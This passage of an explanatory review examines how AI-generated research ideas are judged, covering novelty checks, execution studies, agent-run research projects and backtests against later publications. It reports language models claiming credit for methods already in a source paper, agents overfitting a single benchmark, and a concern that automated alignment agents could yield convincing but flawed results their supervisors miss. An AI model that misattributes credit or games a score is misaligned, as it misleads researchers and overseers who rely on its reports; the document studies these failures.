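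This may be because a disguised paper keeps all of its original claims, so several of them can be traced to the same source. When a model arrives at an old idea on its own, its version may share only the central claim with the earlier paper.

### What a search cannot reach

A search can miss work published in another language, as well as work that was never published. Liu and colleagues tested only English-language AI research, so their results do not show how well a check would recognize an idea first published in Japanese.

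Work from another field may be indexed under unfamiliar terms. A beekeeper looking for a way to predict swarming would search for "swarming", but an engineer might have published one as "early warning of colony fission from vibration data". Embedding-based search can match some of these terms. The search is most likely to fail where the two fields have never cited each other, which is also where an idea generator is most likely to present a connection as new.

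### Recombination or copying?

People can disagree about whether an idea is new even when they have the earlier paper. Gupta and Pruthi's scale gives a 4, which counts as plagiarism, to a method assembled from a few earlier papers without credit. Shahid and colleagues define a unique combination of known parts as novel, so the same proposal could count as both plagiarized and novel.

Plagiarism depends on whether the writer gives credit, while novelty depends on what already existed, so adding a citation can fix plagiarism without making the idea any newer. Plagiarism of ideas also has no settled standard. Gupta and Pruthi knew of no authoritative scale for measuring it, and the options were still under discussion in a commentary described in Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026).

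Language models often fail to credit a source even when they have been given it. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RINI*, had models write proposals after reading a paper that had already introduced the central method. Of 175 usable proposals, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant, but only 61 credited it with the method. Seventy-one claimed some other difference from the paper as their contribution, but in 37 of those cases the paper already contained that too.

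Du and colleagues then built a program that checks each claim against the paper before editing the proposal. It corrected 72% of the faulty proposals, compared with 39% for a model that was given the same paper and revised the proposals directly. The edits changed who received credit but did not change the research question or method.

Checking each claim separately can give a more precise answer than "new" or "old", but only if the program identifies the right source. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. However, it ranked the paper behind the borrowed part first in only 25 cases, compared with 74 for a simple ranking by shared words. On the disputed claims, it ranked the reviewer's paper first for 21% of proposals, compared with 37% for a ranking by embeddings. The reviewers were sometimes wrong about these papers, and some were not disputing novelty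 at all. When annotators checked 100 of the disputes, a majority considered only 59 genuine.

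## Do AI ideas hold up when they are carried out?

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out. In an execution study, researchers or AI agents carry out the ideas, and evaluators judge the results. Such studies are rare because each idea can take weeks of work. The main studies have conflicting results on whether AI or human ideas do better, and much of the conflict comes from differences in their tasks.

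### The Stanford execution study

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up the blind comparison in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from that comparison, 24 from AI and 19 from people:

1. **Assignment.** Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who or what had written it.
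2. **Execution.** They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change. The work took 103 hours on average.
3. **Review.** Another 58 researchers wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code, using nearly the same form as in the first study.

The table shows the average scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for the same ideas before and after execution. The effectiveness score was a forecast before execution and a judgment of the results afterward.

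| Quality | AI before | AI after | Change | Human before | Human after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. If reviewers had simply been harsher on finished papers than on proposals, both groups' scores should have fallen about equally.

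It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ones. Their final scores were lower on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when each idea counted once. The human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty when each review counted separately, but that method overstates the evidence.

Neither group did well. On the review form, an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major AI conference, and 6 meant barely good enough to be accepted.

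### What the first reviewers had missed

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that an AI idea would deserve publication if it produced significant improvements. Reviewers who judged the ideas after execution could see the results. For example, they marked down an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it barely improved on prompting a model to be empathetic. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

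Some AI plans were also unrealistic. One relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six of the 24 proposed having people evaluate the results, and the researchers switched these to automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so the changes explain only a small part of the gap.

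The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a failed experiment does not make an idea less novel. The finished papers may have shown that a vaguely described method was a small variation on a known one. Or disappointed reviewers may have lowered every score, since overall scores after execution correlated strongly with all the others. The study cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, against 113 for human ideas), which may have hurt the results. However, reviewers gave the two groups the same average score for code quality and almost the same score for following the original plan. Another 23 people started but did not finish, and only one of them stopped because of the assigned idea, which was too vague to carry out.

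As in the first study, the AI ideas came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting, so the results may not apply to newer models or to other kinds of research.

### Could it be regression to the mean?

When people pick something because it scored unusually well, its next score is usually lower. This is regression to the mean, and it happens because high scorers tend to have been lucky as well as good. The expected second score is:

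average + reliability × (first score − average)

Suppose bee researchers rate 100 ideas, the average score is 5, and the reliability of the scores is 0.5. An idea picked because it scored 7 should then score about 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 when it is rated again. It loses half of its two-point lead even if nothing is wrong with it.

This does not explain the Stanford result, because nobody picked those ideas for their high scores. In a random sample, some ideas were lucky the first time and others unlucky, so the average should stay about the same, as the human averages for novelty, excitement and effectiveness did.

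A random sample can still score above the full set by chance, and the 24 AI ideas did. Their expected effectiveness averaged 6.00, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the two full sets of AI ideas in the first study. If the scores had a reliability of 0.5, the larger of these differences would account for a drop of about 0.26 points. Even if the first scores had been pure noise, it would account for only 0.52 of the actual 1.88-point drop. The same calculation for the other three measures also explains less than a third of each drop.

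A stronger version of the objection is that the generator's ranking step had already selected the AI ideas. If the ranking model and the first reviewers overrated ideas because of the same features, the selected ideas would have looked better to both than they were. This effect was probably small, because the ranking barely agreed with the reviewers' scores.

A general bias in favor of AI proposals is the more likely explanation. Reviewers may have given them too much credit for ambitious plans or fluent writing.

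The scores given before execution also did little to predict the scores given afterward. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between the two was −0.02 for novelty and −0.09 overall. Among the human ideas, it was −0.08 for novelty and 0.16 overall. With so few ideas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. But these figures give a developer no reason to expect that the proposals reviewers like best will produce the best results.

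### Rated novelty against measured performance

In the Stanford study, reviewers judged the results. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-Bench*, measured them instead. They took seven tasks from machine-learning competitions, such as predicting rainfall from satellite data, and had AI agents propose and program their own methods. An agent's score was the share of the gap it closed between a simple starting method and the best human entry:

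score = 100 × (agent − starting method) / (best human − starting method)

The best agent, which ran on a Gemini model, averaged 9.3. OpenAI's o1 model then rated how innovative each method was, and its ratings had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the methods' measured performance.

This is weak evidence about novelty. A language model supplied the ratings, and most methods barely improved on the starting point, so there was little success to predict. The agents were also poor at carrying out ideas. When Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent ideas from leading papers and top competitors, its average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. Those ideas had already worked for people, so the agent probably coded them badly. A promising new idea could have failed for the same reason.

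Newer agents are much better programmers, which makes it easier to see where else they fail.

### Agents on unpublished questions

Most research has no leaderboard. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "shadow evaluations" to test agents on more open questions. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. The paper's authors then review the agent's work.

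Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. The first concerned the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was built for. Claude had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on model usage and additional computing power for experiments.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. On originality, the papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But both authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

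The trouble came when the first ideas failed:

- On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.
- On the table question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".
- A reviewing program repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

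A blind review of proposals would have missed this weakness because it covers only the first idea. Researchers often need a second idea after they see why the first one failed.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors knew that AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approaches. No human team tried to answer the same questions in six days, so nobody knows how people would have done under that limit. The agents also had to produce a paper, even if they had found nothing worth reporting. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. They reran the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

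The problem also occurs on questions that have a score. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that recent models' best attempts to match a new training method developed by humans achieved only 15% of its gain.

### A society of 936 agents

The largest collection of AI-run studies comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates it to November 19, 2026. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, writes that people chose the topics and set the budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models.

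Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' work with human research in two ways. In the first, two Gemini models rated agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, without seeing who had written them. The table shows the agents' average lead or deficit:

| Quality | Agents compared with humans |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
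| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The novelty gap is small, and it comes from language models' ratings, which the preprint itself gives reason to distrust. The team tried 21 setups in which a language model judged papers from their text alone, and all of them failed a simple check that used scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured program of replications. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

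The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' most popular subject.

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

This is better evidence than the Gemini ratings for the claim in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) that the agents introduced "far fewer novel concepts". Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves.

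However, the human papers had an advantage because major conferences had accepted all of them, and conference reviewers look for new contributions. If conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and none of the rejected papers introduced anything new, only 0.25 × 90% = 22.5% of all submissions would introduce something new, which is close to the agents' 20%. In practice, many rejected papers propose new methods, so selection probably exaggerates the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

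The agents' incentives may have mattered too. Their community credited negative and positive results equally, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. A careful negative result can be valuable without introducing a concept. But Maier also reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. The agent working on the table question for Kirgis and colleagues made much the same mistake.

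### Where AI methods beat human ideas

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the strongest result in AI's favor. In the study, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel, repeating the same steps for up to 48 hours:

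1. Read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far.
2. Propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results.
3. Train the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. Receive a score and post it for the other agents.

The team scored each method on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behavior. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

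For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then carried out the ideas. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, while people supplied about four ideas per problem and never saw how any of those ideas performed. If all the methods' scores had come from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1. The agents would then usually have won even though their ideas were no better on average than the human ones.

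The human ideas also could not be revised after a test exposed a fixable flaw. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities. A researcher who saw that result would normally adjust the method and try again.

Trying many methods is still useful if the winner is really better and not just lucky. For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

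### Better, but not much newer

The agents' winning methods were not especially original. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one basic approach from the literature. LLM judges with web search scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 out of 100 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, close to the 36 and 41 they gave the human ideas.

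Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea in each of 30 new runs, and these runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on one problem, five agents each started from a different human idea but soon moved toward the same family of methods.

The team then tested whether more novelty would help. In two more runs, an agent could train a model only if an LLM judge rated the proposed method surprising enough. This raised the winners' novelty scores to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking.

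Their benchmark scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In a separate audit, another AI system tried to provoke misbehavior in simulated conversations. The more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These results are more direct evidence than MLRC-Bench's correlation because the team deliberately varied the methods' novelty. But they cover only two problems, and language models again did the rating.

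### What the acceptance of AI-written papers shows

Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. In the best-known case, a manuscript by the system The AI Scientist passed review at a workshop of the ICLR conference in 2025. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes it as the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal peer review. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the developers submitted three manuscripts and withdrew the successful one, as agreed beforehand. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

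These cases show that a machine can write a paper that reviewers accept, but they are weaker evidence of how often it can do so. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The AI Scientist's developers reduced this problem by reporting all three of their submissions, but three papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

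Acceptance is also an indirect measure of novelty, since reviewers weigh other qualities too.

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, offers a larger sample. Every paper had an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 48 of the 253 complete submissions were accepted. Three language models reviewed all of them first. Human experts saw only the 79 with the highest scores, so they would never have seen an original paper that the models scored poorly.

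The human coauthors reported how much of each paper was AI's work. About 59 submissions had at least 95% AI contribution at every stage, from hypothesis to writing. Seven of these were accepted, a rate of 12%, compared with about 21% for the rest. With so few papers, chance could explain the difference. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage were accepted about as often as the others.

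Several coauthors complained that the models lacked creativity, and one said theirs struggled to go beyond the templates it was given. Bianchi and colleagues add that human reviewers found some of the work technically correct but uncreative. People also contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs than to the analysis and writing, so the accepted papers cannot show how good the ideas would have been without human help.

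A finished paper can also hide how the work was done. More than half of the submissions to Agents4Science had at least one reference that an automatic check could not find. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories later assessed 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None of the papers met all the criteria scientists had set.

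### Which tasks favor which result

The studies gave AI systems very different starting points and compared them with very different human work.

| Study | What the AI received | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | A broad topic | None | Ideas written on request | AI ideas lost their early lead |
| Zhang and colleagues | A competition task | A score on practice data | The best competition entry | The best agent closed 9.3% of the gap |
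| Kirgis and colleagues | A research question | Reviews by AI programs | The standard of a major conference | Both papers rejected |
| Ahmad and colleagues, as told by Maier | A topic | Experiments and reviews by other agents | Accepted conference papers | Far fewer new concepts |
| Chen and colleagues | A measurable problem | A score after every attempt | Ideas that people could not test | AI methods won on all seven problems |

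AI agents did best when somebody else had already defined success, each test was quick, and the agents could make many attempts. Under those conditions, an agent does not need to predict which of its ideas will work, because it can test them and compare their scores. It can succeed with ordinary ideas if it tries enough of them and keeps improving the best.

Agents can still do badly when they have a score, as the MLRC-Bench agents did. They were older models with at most a few hours per attempt on most tasks, and they were compared with the winners of real competitions, who had been able to test and revise their methods. The people compared with Chen and colleagues' agents could not test and revise theirs. A fairer test would give both sides the same number of attempts.

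AI did worst when it also had to decide what would count as a good answer and when to give up on an approach. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received reviews instead of a score, and could learn from them that the work was inadequate, but not which new direction would be better.

The score also has to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single benchmark for resistance to malicious instructions, and the agents' winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one similar benchmark that the agents had not seen, and made the model 12% worse on another. Using several benchmarks at once largely prevented this, but people had to choose and check them first.

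For some research, nobody can yet supply such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is true of research on keeping advanced AI systems safe. Much of that work depends on judgments that are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. More attempts would not help, because nobody could reliably tell which had succeeded.

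## Can later publications serve as the answer key?

In a backtest, the evaluator gives a model only the literature from before a chosen past date, then compares the model's ideas with papers published later. Investors test trading rules on old prices in the same way. The method needs no panel of experts, and nobody has to carry out the ideas.

### How a backtest works

1. **Freeze the literature.** The evaluator chooses a cutoff date and collects papers from before it.
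2. **Choose a model.** Its training data should end before the test period begins.
3. **Collect ideas.** The model proposes ideas using only the frozen literature.
4. **Match.** A program finds the later papers closest to each idea and decides whether any is close enough to count.
5. **Score.** The evaluator counts the matches, or weights them by citations or by acceptance at leading conferences.

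*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) recommends a cutoff at least four years in the past, so that researchers have had time to act. Its astronomy pilot sets the cutoff at the end of 2020. A cutoff that early conflicts with the second step, because current models were trained on text from well after 2020. A model whose training data ends in June 2026 could not complete a clean four-year test until mid-2030, when few people would still be using it.

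Information from after the cutoff can reach a model in several ways, and the hardest to prevent is through its training data. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether models can recover a paper's idea from the earlier works it cites. The benchmark withholds the paper but cannot rule out that it was in a model's training data.

Search tools can also leak later information. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical studies, found that databases may list a paper under January 1 when they lack its month and day, so a November paper can pass for a January one. Its tools recheck every date and remove links to citing papers. Web pages can also have an old date but newer content, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a language model to check each search result for signs of later information.

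### HindSight and ratings of novelty

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, set the cutoff at June 2023 and had the model Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Half came from a system that started from a particular paper and retrieved related ones. The other half came from a plain prompt that named only the topic. Jiang compared them with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months, using embeddings, and counted a similarity of at least 0.96 as a match. Each matching paper received an impact score:

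impact = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

An idea's score was the impact of its best match, or zero if it had none.

| | With retrieval | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| LLM judge, overall (1 to 10) | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| LLM judge, novelty (1 to 10) | 6.68 | 7.11 |

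The LLM judge gave the two systems nearly equal overall ratings but rated the plain prompt's ideas as more novel. Among the retrieval system's ideas, HindSight scores correlated at −0.29 with the judge's novelty ratings and at 0.25 with its feasibility ratings.

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never materialize. Some examples support this, including a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that the judge gave 8 out of 10 even though it was too broad to match any paper. But the correlation would be negative even if both measures worked perfectly, because researchers are less likely to publish ideas far from what they are already thinking about.

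The 81% depends on the similarity threshold, so it can't be read as the share of ideas that came true. Similarities between AI texts ranged only from about 0.91 to 0.98, and at a threshold of 0.93 nearly every idea matched something. The retrieval system led at every threshold, so its lead is more reliable than either percentage. Its median score was 0.403, almost exactly what a conference paper with very few citations earns. The scores therefore probably depended mostly on whether any of an idea's matches, nine on average, had appeared at a leading conference.

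Llama could also have read some papers from the test period, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but one of the successes Jiang highlights is a match with IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. Jiang also chose topics that had at least 100 later papers, which nobody could have known in June 2023. These advantages affect the match rates more than the comparison between the two systems, because both systems had them.

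HindSight does not penalize old ideas. A system that restated its starting paper would probably match the follow-up work. A backtest therefore needs a search for prior art before the cutoff as well as matches after it.

### IdeaTaste: a whole field as the reference

*IdeaTaste* compares large sets of AI proposals with what entire research communities published next. Its developers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, set a literature cutoff at the end of 2025 and collected 11,566 papers from January to August 2026 as the reference. The papers cover four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research, and world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions.

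Agents running on six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Several of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026. The team tried four setups:

- The agent received only a description of the area.
- It also received a topic.
- It received a list of the area's most common tasks and methods instead of a topic.
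- It received a topic and could read other agents' earlier proposals.

A language model summarized every proposal and paper in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, an LLM judge then compared these parts with those of the five closest proposals. A part counted as covered if at least one proposal matched it.

Rarer matches counted for more. Each part's weight was −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that matched another 2026 paper on that part. In automated research, 38.3% of papers shared a motivation with another paper and 3.0% shared a research plan, so a matching plan counted about 3.7 times as much as a matching motivation.

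### What the percentages mean

On average, the agents reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The human level is the score the 2026 papers get when the team compares them with one another, and it is low because researchers rarely publish the same idea twice. The 18% is therefore not the share of proposals that came true or the share of papers the agents anticipated.

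In automated research, for example, the papers covered 10.53% of one another's weighted parts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, when given topics, covered 2.09%, about 20% of the human level.

The human level is hard to reach because researchers writing 2026 papers could read other work from that year, and some papers continued earlier ones by the same group. Each area also had between 1,136 and 5,188 papers, while each standard set of proposals had 300. To test whether this difference in size explained the gap, the team enlarged some sets of proposals by up to 17 times. Matching rose slowly and leveled off far below the human level.

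Leakage probably did not inflate the scores. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have been trained on some of the reference papers, but they reached 14% of the human level for ideas, compared with 26% for the two models trained before 2026.

### Broad directions and concrete approaches

The agents worked on the same subjects as researchers much more often than they proposed the same methods. This table shows the share of automated-research papers that matched on each part. Both models received topics.

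| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that turning a known problem into a concrete approach is the main bottleneck. But human papers also share approaches much less often than problems, because an approach is more specific. As a percentage of the human level, DeepSeek still fell from 18% on problems to 10% on approaches and 3% on plans, which supports the conclusion. Llama's results don't support it, because Llama did slightly better on approaches (35%) than on problems (28%).

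One of the team's examples concerns language models that are too large for a device's memory and have to keep fetching parts of themselves from slow storage. A 2026 paper describes retraining the component that chooses the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. Qwen3.8-27B wrote two proposals on the same problem. One also suggested retraining that component, while the other suggested leaving the model unchanged and predicting from the prompt which parts it would need.

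A separate analysis of DeepSeek's proposals in automated research labeled each one by task and method. When agents could read one another's proposals, they covered tasks that made up 94.5% of the task labels on human papers and methods that made up 91% of the method labels, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. Even that figure overstates their coverage, because their proposals had twice as many combinations each as the human papers did.

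### Recovering one particular paper

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a narrower task in *AI Idea Bench 2025*. They collected 3,495 AI conference papers that first appeared after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. They gave idea generators each paper's topic and five earlier papers that had inspired it. A language model then compared the generated ideas with the target paper's motivation and experimental plan, scored the resemblance from 0 to 5, and kept the best score.

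The topic and the inspiring papers both come from the target publication, so the AI system does not have to find the problem or decide what to read. This makes the task closer to completing someone else's idea than to forecasting a field.

The AI Scientist scored highest, with 3.59 for motivation and 2.73 for the plan. The generator from Si and colleagues' study scored 2.81 and 2.02. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, however, language models rated Si and colleagues' generator as more original than The AI Scientist. The studies used different underlying models, but we would expect this reversal if scoring ideas by whether they recover a published paper favors conventional ones.

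Qiu and colleagues also used a multiple-choice test, in which a language model decides which of four papers an idea most resembles. A generator passes if the model picks the target paper for any idea in its batch. The AI Scientist passed 61% of the time for motivation, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the batch size. If each choice were random, a batch of one would pass 25% of the time and a batch of three 58%.

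The benchmark's feasibility score relies on citations to papers related to each step of a plan. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that a method's influence does not show that it suits the step.

### Training a judge on citations

Other researchers use later citations to train models to recognize promising ideas. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by subfield and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

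Training raised their best judge's accuracy on a test set from 69.7% to 82.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. On papers from 2025, which were published later than those in the training pairs, the judge improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The judge was compared with other models, so these results do not show whether it would beat a scientist. The papers in each test pair also differed widely in citations, which makes the pairs easier to judge than most real choices.

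Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. Three language models, voting by majority, preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with a judge that had never learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas.

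In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) predicted citation counts instead of choosing between two papers. Their predictions for papers from early 2021 had a rank correlation of 0.62 with actual citations over five years. Some of that correlation may reflect differences between fields, because they did not adjust the counts by field.

### Predicting which idea will work

Later papers also contain experimental results, which are a better answer key than citations for whether an idea works. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict which method won on most of those benchmarks.

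They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searched papers from before June 2024. It then predicted 77% of 1,585 newer pairs correctly, up from about 52% before training. Authors usually publish when their own method wins, so a model could do well by picking the newer method. They checked for this, and accuracy barely depended on whether the newer method had won.

Twenty-five language-processing researchers predicted the results for a harder set of 45 pairs, with five researchers working on each pair:

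| Predictor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 29 of 45 (64.4%) |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 of 45 (60.0%) |
| Majority of five researchers | 22 of 45 (48.9%) |

The system beat the majority by only seven pairs, which could be chance. The "best" researchers also have an advantage, because the team selected them by their scores on these same pairs.

Wen and colleagues then tested their system on 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, taken from the Stanford execution study, whose results were still unpublished. The system was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

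This kind of test does not reward agreement with a field's fashions, but it does not measure novelty either.

### The predictability objection

The main objection to backtests is that they reward ideas other people were going to have anyway. An idea nobody else would have had matches no later publication and scores zero, however good it is.

Suppose an idea would contribute v if somebody carried it out, and other researchers have a chance q of publishing it during the test period. A backtest that weights matches by value gives it an expected score of q × v. The gain from having an AI system propose it is closer to (1 − q) × v, because with probability q the field would have gotten the idea anyway. In this example, the numbers are invented:

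| Idea | v | q | Expected score | Gain from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a thermometer to an existing swarm detector | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Predict swarming with whale-call software | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The backtest prefers the thermometer, although the whale-call idea adds over 20 times as much.

One reply is that backtests measure value, while other methods can measure novelty. Jiang accepts what he calls "conformity bias" for this reason. A match is some evidence of value, since a research team thought the idea was worth months of work. Not finding a match is much weaker evidence against an idea, but a backtest counts it as a failure.

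*IdeaTaste* tested whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which. Proposals that matched a paper scored 54 out of 100 for expected success, and unmatched proposals scored 47. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were weaker.

There is little evidence for this. The two groups had nearly the same overall rating (39 and 38), and reviewers' forecasts predicted results poorly in the Stanford execution study. An average is also weak evidence about the few exceptional ideas that the objection is about.

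The same reviews suggest that matching is a poor guide to which model has better ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but its rating of 46.9 was closest to the human papers' 49.5. *IdeaTaste* cautions that close matching does not imply higher quality.

### Early arrival and longer waits

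A second reply is that a predictable idea is still useful if it arrives early. An evaluator could give more credit for matching a paper published two years after the cutoff than for matching one published two months after it. Neither HindSight nor *IdeaTaste* does this. The omission matters especially for *IdeaTaste*, whose reference papers cover only eight months. Work on many of those papers had probably begun before the cutoff, so an agent that matched them may have had the idea after their authors did. Giving more credit for earlier ideas would fix that problem, but ideas that nobody else ever has would still score zero.

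Waiting longer would help with ideas that are ahead of their time. It would also let more proposals match a later paper by coincidence, because the pool of later papers keeps growing. To separate foresight from coincidence, an evaluator could collect proposals from researchers at the cutoff date and measure how many of them match later papers. *IdeaTaste* compares AI proposals with finished papers, which is a different standard.

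### Citations and shared models

Weighting matches by citations adds further biases. Li and Jacobson note that citation counts vary by field, can be manipulated, and disadvantage recent work and early-career researchers. A paper may also be cited because it provides useful software or comes from a famous laboratory, rather than for its idea.

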